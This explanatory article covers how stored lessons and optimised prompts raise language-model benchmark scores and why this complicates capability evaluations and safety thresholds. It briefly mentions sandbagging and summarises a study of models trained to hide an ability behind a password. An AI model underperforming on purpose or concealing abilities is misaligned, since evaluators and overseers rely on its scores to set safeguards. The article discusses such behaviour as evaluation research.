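# How cheap prompt-level gains can shift capability evaluations of large language models

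## What does a capability evaluation measure, and what is elicitation?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text and can then produce text of its own. It can answer exam questions, write software and, when connected to other programs, operate them. A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do, which researchers call propensity. For example, a capability evaluation could test whether a model can write a convincing scam email, but not how often it agrees to write one.

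Companies run capability evaluations to show that a new model beats the last one, and researchers run them to follow progress. Developers and government institutes also use them to learn, before release, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. The score depends on the model, but also on how evaluators prompt it, which tools they give it and how long they let it work. Since 2025, researchers have published methods that raise benchmark scores by several points just by changing the text the model reads, sometimes for under $20. Whether this is a concern depends on what a score means.

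### Tasks, attempts and scores

Most capability evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", a qualification that matters a lot here.

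A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at one task. A rollout on a maths problem is some written reasoning and an answer, while one on a software task may take hundreds of turns of editing files and running tests. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so two rollouts of the same task can end differently.

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Mean@32 is that share averaged over 32 independent attempts per task. Both estimate the same quantity, but Mean@32 varies less by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score on a single run will typically be about 9 percentage points away from 50%, while its average over 32 runs will typically be within about 1.6 points. A score labelled pass@1 can also be an average over several runs. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers report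 AI abilities, cites a pass@1 score of 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. That score is a mean over 25 trials. Some evaluators count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. This gives higher scores, and a reader who mistakes them for pass@1 will overrate the model.

### Weights, context and elicitation

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and they then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it answers, including instructions, the question, stored notes and its own earlier turns. Every user of a given model gets the same weights, but the context differs from one conversation to the next, and changing it only requires editing text.

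Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full ability on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, describes it as unlocking or enhancing abilities that are latent in a model after training.

Some notation helps to keep the pieces apart. Let S(m, e, b) be the score on a fixed test of model m, under elicitation method e, with inference budget b. The budget is the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), turns or money that the model may spend on a task. Here m means the model as its developer delivered it, so any later fine-tuning counts as part of e. If an evaluator used method e₀ and budget b₀, and a more determined tester would have used e₁ and b₁, then

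elicitation gap = S(m, e₁, b₁) − S(m, e₀, b₀).

A model has no single elicitation gap, because the gap depends on which stronger method is chosen for comparison. A prompt-level gain is the special case in which e₁ and e₀ differ only in the context, with the weights unchanged. If the budget also rises, the gap reflects both changes, and a careful comparison has to separate their effects.

In an invented task, a model reads two login records from 12 January, one from a London office at 14:10 and one from a New York office at 09:40, each in local time, and has to say which login came first. With a bare prompt, it compares the clock readings and answers New York, which is wrong because 09:40 in New York is 14:40 in London. The tester then adds one line telling the model to convert all times to a single time zone before comparing them, and the model answers London. Suppose it succeeds in 2 of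 32 rollouts with the bare prompt and in 30 of 32 with the extra line. Then S(m, e₀, b) is about 0.06, S(m, e₁, b) is about 0.94, and the gap is about 0.88. An evaluator who tried only the bare prompt would have reported that this model can't compare times across time zones.

The extra line may have drawn out an ability or supplied one. If the tester had written "the answer is London", the model's success would not be evidence of ability. General advice about time zones is different, because the model still has to do the conversion and the same advice helps with records it has never seen. The boundary is blurry, and stored lessons are close to it. The distinction probably matters less when assessing risk, because a malicious user can paste in the same line.

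Published results often leave out e and b. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim reported without its elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. In their audit, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed which setting the researchers had used. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to document the elicitation procedure, system version, environment and success criteria.

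### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A model that completes a task fairly can do that task, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed in that particular setup. The model may lack the ability, or it may have misread the request, run out of tokens, or needed a tool it wasn't given. Safety training may have led it to refuse. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

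Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, build their case on this asymmetry. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited as much as possible. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a new scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. The model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The rise from 5% to 71% is an elicitation gap of 66 percentage points. The last 29 points come from allowing more attempts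 and counting successes more generously. Few cases are this dramatic, but Barnett and Thiergart also cite benchmarks on which an unchanged model's score rose gradually as people found better ways to run it.

They also raise the possibility of prompt-level gains through in-context learning, in which a model learns how to do something from material in its context, with no change to its weights. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe but could still reach the required level by learning the missing parts this way.

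Let S*(m, b) be the best score that any method could get from model m with budget b. Nobody knows S*, but S(m, e, b) can't exceed it, so a measured score is usually a lower bound. A single run can still score too high because of luck, answers that leaked into the training data, or a loophole in the marking. The bound also applies only to the tasks on the test. Bengio and colleagues find in the safety report that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in real work. So a score can understate what the model would achieve on the test with a better prompt, while overstating how useful the model is in real work.

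Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* instead defines a capability evaluation as producing an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The tester picks the measure, builds a stand-in task, elicits the best possible performance on it, and extrapolates from the result. This conflicts with the lower-bound view less than it seems to. Where the danger is human misuse, Redwood's upper bound holds only if the testers elicit at least as well as the people they stand in for. That assumption can be reasonable, since a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably better at elicitation than all the likely lone terrorists put together. Barnett and Thiergart accept this approach in principle for misuse, but they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss threats or under-elicit, and they note that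 attackers who hold the weights start from the same position as the evaluators. The main disagreement is about how often the assumption is true. An easy new method that any user can copy makes the assumption less safe, at least until the testers have tried the method too.

### Ways to raise a score after training

The available methods differ in what they change and in who can use them.

- Prompting changes the wording of the request, for instance by adding worked examples (few-shot prompting), and anyone who can type to the model can do it.
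- Stored lessons add to the context an experience library, a list of short lessons from earlier attempts, as in the method Training-Free GRPO; anyone with ordinary paid access and some practice tasks can build one.
- Tools and scaffolds change what the model can do between one turn and the next, such as running code, searching the web or checking its own work, and they take a programmer with access to the model through an API (a connection for other software).
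- A larger inference budget changes how long the model works or how many answers it produces before someone picks the best, and it is open to anyone who can pay, within the provider's limits.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, so it is open to the developer, to anyone who downloads a model with public weights, and to customers where a company sells fine-tuning as a service.

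The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from using 5 to 20 times as much computing power in training. This estimate covers elicitation techniques as a group, not prompting alone. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the input contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, few-shot prompting worked moderately well, and directly steering the model's internal activity was ineffective. This ranking might not carry over to ordinary models, because an ability that someone has deliberately hidden may behave differently from one that a bare prompt fails to bring out.

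### Dangerous abilities and capability thresholds

Developers test models for dangerous abilities so that they can find them before criminals do and decide which precautions a model needs. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the company must tighten security and restrict what users can get from the model.

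OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning tests and applies some precautions before a model reaches one of the company's thresholds.

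*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models and publishes guidelines for eliciting their abilities. It found capability thresholds in nine of the policies and commitments on elicitation in seven. Most companies describe their thresholds in words and leave room for judgement, but xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, so a gain of a few points could in principle decide whether a model crosses a threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

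A developer may have to restrict its work on a model before it is sure that the model has crossed a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber capability. The company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving the model (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Many training and research jobs stopped until engineers could move them to environments that met the new requirements. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The company also paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

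## How can lessons written into the prompt raise a score without training?

Developers usually raise a finished model's score by training it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader marks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make behaviour that earned high marks more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have kept the attempts and the marking but left the weights unchanged. Instead, a language model writes notes on what went right and wrong, and the notes go into the context. One of these methods follows a particular reinforcement-learning algorithm almost step by step, which makes the two easy to compare.

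### GRPO with and without weight updates

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For one question q, the model produces a group of G attempts, o₁ to o_G. A grader gives each attempt a reward rᵢ, often simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then works out an advantage for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

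Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage is positive if the attempt did better than the model's average attempt at the same question, and negative if it did worse.

Suppose five attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49, about 1.22, and each wrong one gets −0.4 / 0.49, about −0.82. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been 2 and the others would have had −0.5 each, so a rare success gets more weight. If all five had been correct or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal for GRPO.

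The advantages set the direction in which the algorithm moves the weights. Leaving out some safeguards, it moves them so as to increase

A₁ log π(o₁ | q) + … + A_G log π(o_G | q)

where π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, produces attempt oᵢ. The text of the two correct attempts becomes more likely and the text of the three wrong ones less likely. The safeguards limit how far one update can go and penalise the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

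Researchers at Tencent's Youtu Lab published a version that leaves the weights alone, in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025). It starts with an empty experience library and repeats five steps:

1. The model attempts each practice question several times with the current library in its prompt, and a grader marks each attempt, as in GRPO.
2. The method sets aside any group in which every attempt got the same mark.
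3. The same model summarises each remaining attempt step by step. It notes which lessons the attempt used and, given the mark and the correct answer, where the attempt went wrong or took a detour.
4. The model reads all the summaries for one question together, explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and proposes lessons in words. The researchers call this a semantic advantage, and it takes the place of the number Aᵢ.
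5. Once it has proposals from the whole batch of questions, the model edits the library. It can add a lesson, delete a poor one, modify an existing one or keep the library as it is.

In the maths experiments, the model went through a set of 100 practice problems three times, with five attempts at each problem every time, for a total of 1,500 attempts. The main model was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights and is expensive to fine-tune. The test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students with 30 problems a year, and the practice problems came from a different collection. At test time, the model got each problem with the finished library and an instruction to read the lessons first.

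When the model could also run code, it ended up with 48 lessons. According to the editing prompt, each lesson should have at most 32 words and cover strategy rather than particular calculations. The model didn't always follow these instructions, and one lesson about compass directions has more than 50 words. Tencent has since built the method into its software for agents (models that act through tools), as *Youtu-Agent* (2025) describes.

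### The rectangle problem

One AIME problem from the Tencent paper illustrates what the lessons are like and how hard it is to credit them. Two rectangles, ABCD and EFGH, each have a side on the same straight line, with the points D, E, C and F on it in that order. The points A, D, H and G lie on one circle. If BC = 16, AB = 107, FG = 17 and EF = 184, how long is CE?

Without lessons, the model drew both rectangles on the same side of the line and got the wrong answer, CE = 199 − √8481, or about 106.9. With the library in its prompt, the model set CE = x and noted that x had to be between 0 and 107, because E lies between D and C. It drew the second rectangle on the opposite side of the line from the first. The circle condition then gave x² − 398x + 30576 = 0, with solutions 104 and 294. The model discarded 294 and correctly answered 104. It cited a lesson to "validate solutions lie within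 bounded regions or segments, not on extensions". The researchers also credit a lesson to "carefully interpret directional phrases like 'beyond B'" with fixing the order of the points.

The causal link between the lessons and the correct answer is less clear than *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* claims. The decisive change was putting the second rectangle on the other side of the line, which none of the four lessons printed with the solution recommends. The first answer also satisfies every condition stated in the problem, and fails only because AIME answers are always whole numbers. The model might well draw the rectangles differently from one attempt to the next by chance alone. A pair of attempts can therefore illustrate what lessons look like, but average scores over many attempts are needed to tell whether they help.

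### GEPA: breeding better prompts

Before Training-Free GRPO, other methods had models write notes on their own mistakes. In Reflexion (2023), a model writes a critique of a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) keeps a memory of strategies and code snippets from one question to the next, and updates it during the test without needing an answer key.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, search for a better set of instructions instead of building up a list of lessons. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA can improve systems with several prompts, such as one prompt for writing search queries and another for composing the final answer. It works like this:

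1. GEPA divides the practice tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting system on every selection task.
2. It picks one version of the system from the pool of versions so far and runs it on a few feedback tasks, recording the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
3. A language model reads this record along with the scores and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error messages. It works out which instructions caused the trouble and rewrites one prompt. This is the mutation.
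4. The new version attempts the same few tasks. If it beats its parent, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every selection task. Otherwise GEPA throws it away.
5. When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the selection set.

In step 2, GEPA looks at each selection task separately. It keeps every version that has the top score on at least one task, unless another version scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. The remaining versions form a Pareto front. If GEPA worked only on the best version so far, the search would tend to get stuck refining a single strategy.

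Suppose there are three selection tasks. Version A solves tasks 1 and 2, version B solves only task 3, and version C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does and more. A leads on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA next picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. A search that always picked the version with the highest average score would stay with A and lose whatever in B's prompt helped solve task 3.

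Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Prompts found with the Pareto rule scored 12.4 points above the starting prompts on average. Always picking the best version gained 6.1 points, and keeping a shortlist of the top four gained 5.1.

GEPA's prompts can be very different from the originals. One system in the study answers questions by searching twice, and the prompt for its second search was originally a single line requesting a query. GEPA's version fills most of a page. It includes guidance that the first search usually covers only part of the question and that the second should target what is missing. It also includes an example: if the first document has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second search should be for the region.

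### ACE and context collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that prompt optimisers tend to produce short, generic instructions and lose useful detail. Their method, ACE, builds a long list of separate items, called a playbook, and divides the work among three roles. A generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks the items that helped or misled it. A reflector draws lessons from the attempt and its result, refining them for up to five rounds. A curator turns the lessons into a few new items.

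Ordinary code, rather than a model, then merges the new items into the playbook. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed, and the code removes near-duplicates. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so no stronger model was passing knowledge to a weaker one. ACE can go through the practice tasks several times before a test, or update the playbook after each answer during the test.

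The itemised format protects against a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They tracked Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has the model rewrite its whole memory at every step, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps by writing code. By step 60, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model scored with no memory.

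ACE's curator writes only new items, so it can't wipe out the old ones in this way. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE without these incremental updates, it scored 67.3% on AppWorld's standard tasks, compared with 76.2% for the full method. About 70% of ACE's gain on those tasks therefore depended on how it edited the playbook.

The GEPA and ACE papers disagree about how long a good prompt should be. Agrawal and colleagues treat brevity as an advantage of GEPA, whose prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that adds worked examples. Zhang and colleagues think models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant, though they accept that some tasks need only brief instructions or even a single rule. Both papers are probably right about their own benchmarks, since an agent that operates several apps has to know many small facts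 about each one, while a model that solves number puzzles does not.

### Why notes can be enough

One argument for these methods is that text carries much more information than a reward. A pass-or-fail reward contains at most one bit, so the five rewards in the GRPO example contain at most five, even if the attempts run to thousands of words. GRPO also gives every word in a correct attempt the same advantage, including words in a pointless detour, and it needs many attempts to average out this misplaced credit. A model that reads the attempts may immediately identify that the three failures all skipped the same check.

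Agrawal and colleagues make this argument for GEPA, pointing out that a compiler produces an error message when it rejects a program, and that a reward of 0 discards this message. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to control problems, where diagnosing full attempts leads to better decisions than looking at scores alone, but can also cause sharp drops in performance when the attempts are unrepresentative.

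A second reason is that the model may already have the skill but apply it unreliably. Training-Free GRPO, in its standard form, draws lessons only from groups that contain both successes and failures, so every lesson comes from a problem the model has just solved at least once. The lesson only has to make a good approach more frequent, without teaching the model any mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus could almost certainly already work out that a point between D and C can't be further from C than D is, but a reminder could make it check such things more often.

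The wording of a prompt can also hide a skill. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for instructions that would lower a model's score while keeping the task description intact. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With it, GPT-5 Mini's pass@1 on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the drop occurred because the model copied out the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in, so it probably had not lost its ability to do mathematics.

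### Do the lessons have to come from practice?

To test whether any sensible-looking advice would have worked as well, the Tencent researchers removed parts of their method one at a time, an approach known as ablation. All the scores below are for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a tool for running code.

| What the model had | AIME 2024 (Mean@32, %) | AIME 2025 (Mean@32, %) |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0 | 67.9 |
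| Lessons it wrote without practising | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Lessons from practice without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Lessons from practice with one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Lessons from the full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

When the model wrote the same number of lessons without practising, they didn't help at all. This is fairly good evidence that the gain came from what the learned lessons contained rather than from having some advice in the prompt. When the model practised without the correct answers, it could still compare its attempts and side with the majority, but about four fifths of the average gain disappeared. About as much disappeared when the model had only one attempt per problem and so couldn't compare successful attempts with failed ones.

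The last result is hard to interpret because a model with one attempt per problem made only 300 practice attempts instead of 1,500, so it had less practice as well as no way to compare attempts at the same problem. The three weakened versions also scored too close to each other, and to the model with no lessons, to rank with confidence using 30 test problems from each year.

Advice written before practice can lower an agent's score. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can open while it works. When agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote their own skills before solving the tasks, their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Skills curated by experts in the field raised the same agents' pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the loss from self-written skills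 came from the set-up, because the agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the tasks. But some of the skills also contained errors stated with confidence.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied more finely the evidence a model sees when it rewrites the prompt. They ran nine versions of a GEPA-like search on five benchmarks, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B both to do the tasks and to rewrite the prompt. The score rose by 8.0 points on average when the model saw only failed attempts while rewriting, compared with 1.4 points when it saw no attempts. These results mostly fit the idea that practice matters.

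In a third version, the model again wrote new prompts blind, but the search tried five of them on a few examples each time and continued only with one that beat the old prompt. This raised the average score by 4.5 points, so a good part of the benefit can come from testing many prompts and keeping the best, even without understanding the failures. Much of the 8.0-point average gain also came from one maths benchmark, on which the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On a graduate-level science benchmark, the failures-only version lowered the score by 3.1 points.

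Correct answers help more when a task offers little other feedback. On AppWorld, ACE averaged 59.4% when the reflector saw the correct answers and 57.2% when it didn't, against 42.4% for the agent without ACE. Seeing whether the code ran or crashed gave ACE nearly enough feedback to learn from. Labelling numbers in financial documents offers no such signal. When ACE learned during a test of this task without correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% with no playbook to 67.3%. With correct answers, it rose to 76.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop without them to misleading lessons in the playbook.

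*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zhao and colleagues replaced the condensed lessons in several memory systems with meaningless symbols, success rates did not consistently fall. If this holds widely, some of the gains attributed to lessons have another cause, such as the extra attempts a system makes. The AIME ablations suggest otherwise, but they cover only one method, one model and one kind of task. Song and colleagues recommend comparing any memory system with an agent that simply retries under a similar budget, which seems like a sensible minimum.

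### Treating the prompt as something to optimise

By 2026, there were enough of these methods for researchers to study what they had in common. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, describe them all as one loop:

Cₜ₊₁ = f(Cₜ, g(τₜ, rₜ, Cₜ))

Cₜ is the context at round t, τₜ is the record of an attempt and rₜ is its outcome. The function g is reflection, in which a model works out what should change and why, and f is the edit that produces the next context. In ordinary training, g corresponds to computing a gradient (the direction in which to move the weights) and f to taking a step in that direction. *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) draws the same parallel. Vassilyev and colleagues stress that the analogy is loose, since a written diagnosis can be vague, contradictory or wrong in ways that a gradient can't.

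If the analogy holds, familiar training problems should also appear in prompts, and the usual remedies should help. Vassilyev and colleagues added six such remedies to a simplified ACE, separately and together. They tested them on AppWorld, the web-research benchmark BrowseComp+, and RewardBench2, in which a model ranks answers. The agents ran on two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did the reflecting and editing.

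Of the six remedies, two mattered most when all were used together. One was to run several attempts at the same task and show the reflecting model a success beside a failure, much as Training-Free GRPO does. Removing it lowered the score in seven of eight test conditions and made no difference in the eighth. The other was to return to failed tasks until the agent passed them reliably. Removing it lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score on BrowseComp+ by 18.0 points. But on that same test, the full combination scored 51.3%, while ACE with only a running record of past edits scored 56.4%.

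Comparing successes with failures may help because it shows what an edit has to leave alone. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses failures to decide where to look and nearby successes to decide what to preserve. On RewardBench2, ACE's rules lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 67.2% to 62.7%. Adding the comparison with successes raised it to 77.8%. Vassilyev and colleagues suspect that ACE, learning only from failures, kept adding procedures to a task that mostly needed judgement.

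Agents that learn through their prompts also forget. Vassilyev and colleagues followed 57 AppWorld tasks over 30 rounds of editing. Under every version of the method they tracked, the agent solved each task at some point. Yet even with all six remedies, at any given time the agent was failing an average of about 13% of the tasks after solving them within the last five rounds. A new rule would fix one task and break another. This makes it risky to judge such a method by its best round, or to assume a longer search always gives a better prompt.

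### Keeping a growing library useful

Context collapse happens when a model discards too much, but keeping everything can also hurt performance. Song and colleagues tested an agent that stored lessons from every attempt and never merged or removed any. Its performance rose at first but eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory.

Their own system, Hippo, is more selective. It runs several attempts at a task, and a judging model checks for any that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons. If it finds none, the memory stays unchanged. Otherwise, a model compares the attempts and writes a candidate lesson with the conditions under which it applies. It then checks the candidate against similar lessons in memory, merging those that overlap and resolving conflicts by stating when each applies. Hippo improved results with all four models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so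 strong models can benefit from this kind of learning too.

A library of lessons can rest on little evidence even after similar lessons are merged. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 that drew 290 lessons from 147 practice attempts. The same model merged these into 191 guidelines, but 144 of the guidelines, about three quarters, came from a single lesson each. Some of those will be sound, but others will reflect chance events in one attempt.

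Results for agents that write and revise their own skills are mixed too. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), frequent updating of self-written skills helped five models, hurt three and left two unchanged, for an average gain of only 0.44 percentage points. Fixed skills written by someone else did worse, hurting seven of the ten models. Expert skills produced large gains in SkillsBench, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that the benchmarks demand different things. A skill that fits one task closely can mislead an agent when the next task is slightly different.

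### Old skills or new knowledge?

Stored lessons can help a model use an ability it already has or teach it a new one, and Vassilyev and colleagues think teaching has become more common. Early prompt optimisers searched for wording that would get an unreliable model to use abilities it already had. Current models follow instructions well enough that a prompt can teach them new strategies. They see both effects in their own results. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the small models started at around 80%, and the lessons mostly corrected procedural mistakes. On BrowseComp+, they started at 29% to 41% and needed to learn new search strategies.

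It isn't clear how much of that second kind of gain comes from practice, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the lessons and may have contributed search strategies of its own. Some evidence suggests that the choice of reflecting model matters less than one might expect. On the financial labelling task, Zhang and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3.1 as generator and curator and changed only the reflector. Accuracy rose from 70.7% with no playbook to 76.6% with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B, 78.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1 itself and 78.5% with GPT-5.1, so most of the gain didn't require a stronger model.

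Some newer systems do supply knowledge. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking*, the model that edits the context can search the web for facts that the agent's attempts show to be missing. An agent that reads the resulting notes can succeed at tasks whose answers were in neither its weights nor its earlier attempts.

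## How large are the gains, and what do they cost?

Most headline gains from stored lessons and rewritten prompts are between 1 and 20 percentage points. They tend to be small on competition maths and larger on tasks with many rules and conventions that a model has to learn.

### Competition maths and web search

Tencent's main experiment was small. Over its 1,500 attempts at 100 practice problems, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus edited its experience library only three times. The researchers then ran it 32 times on each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They repeated the experiment without the code tool and with three other models. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* gives these Mean@32 scores, in percent, before and after the model had its lessons:

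| Model and set-up | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, no tools | 68.6 → 72.6 | 52.9 → 54.0 | about $8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, code tool | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 | about $18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, code tool | 71.0 → 73.1 | 61.8 → 63.2 | about $8 |
| Qwen3-32B, code tool | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 | about $4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code tool | 13.5 → 14.9 | 9.6 → 11.4 | about $3 |

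All ten scores went up, though not by much. The six DeepSeek gains average 2.8 points. The largest, from 67.9% to 73.3%, amounts to about 1.6 more problems solved in each run of 30. Without tools, the 2025 gain is a third of a problem, which could easily be chance. With the same tool, V3.2-Exp gained less than V3.1-Terminus, even though it started lower and had more room to improve.

The code tool helped much more than the lessons, so an evaluator with time for only one improvement should have added the tool. Without any lessons, it raised V3.1-Terminus's score by 11.4 points on the 2024 problems and 15.0 on the 2025 problems.

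The researchers also tested the method on WebWalkerQA, a benchmark on which an agent answers questions by navigating websites. After training on 100 questions from another collection, in three passes with three attempts each, V3.1-Terminus's pass@1 rose from 63.2% to 67.8%. On a sample of 51 test questions, the much smaller QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, a difference of one question. The researchers suggest that a model must already be fairly good with tools to learn this way. That may be right, but a one-question drop is weak evidence for it.

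### Agents, finance and other specialist work

ACE's gains are several times larger. With ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1's average on AppWorld rose by 17 points, to 59.4%. This average combines the share of individual tasks the agent completes with the share of scenarios in which it completes every version of a task. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the stricter scenario score rose from 42.9% to 64.3%, so the agent also became more dependable. The 59.4% average put DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, about level with the September 2025 leader of AppWorld's public ranking, an IBM agent built on GPT-4.1.

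Zhang and colleagues found that ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average accuracy on two tests about financial reports from 69.1% to 81.9%. Most of the gain came from the test that requires applying financial formulas, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 85.5%. Accuracy also rose from 75.2% to 90.2% on a medical diagnosis test and from 47.8% to 52.9% on writing database queries. The gains are probably larger than on AIME because a model can't deduce details such as how an app returns its results or how a filing labels a number, but it can write them down once it has seen them.

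Zhang and colleagues also ran GEPA on the same tasks, and it raised scores by only 4.0 points on AppWorld, 3.4 on finance and 1.2 on diagnosis. Researchers don't always tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so these figures may somewhat understate GEPA's gains.

GEPA did much better in Agrawal and colleagues' own tests, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks from 53.03 to 65.22. A large part of this gain came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The score there rose from 38% to 69%, though some of that rise probably reflects how bare the starting prompt was, since the system's second search began with the one-line prompt described earlier. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was 8.4 points. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 49.3% to 59.3%, or three more problems out of 30, after GEPA optimised the prompt on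 the 2022 to 2024 exams.

GEPA's prompts also carry over between models. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had found using Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from running the search on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Someone can therefore run the search on a small, cheap model and use the resulting prompts on a better one.

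### Learning, using and measuring

The $18 paid for 38 million input tokens and 6.6 million output tokens, and the practice took less than six hours. Each practice attempt cost 1.2 cents on average, including the summaries and the library edits. The price is low partly because an agent resends most of its conversation at every step, and DeepSeek charges less for text that its servers have recently processed.

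Afterwards, each attempt at an AIME problem used about 60,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, for about $0.02. If a test has N problems and the evaluator makes k attempts at each, at a cost of c per attempt, then

cost of measuring = N × k × c.

Measuring the score with lessons on the two AIME papers costs 60 problems × 32 attempts × $0.02, or about $38, more than twice the cost of the learning. An evaluator who wants to know the gain also has to pay to measure the score without lessons. One attempt per problem would cost only $1.20 but give a much noisier score, and 15 attempts per problem would already cost as much as the learning.

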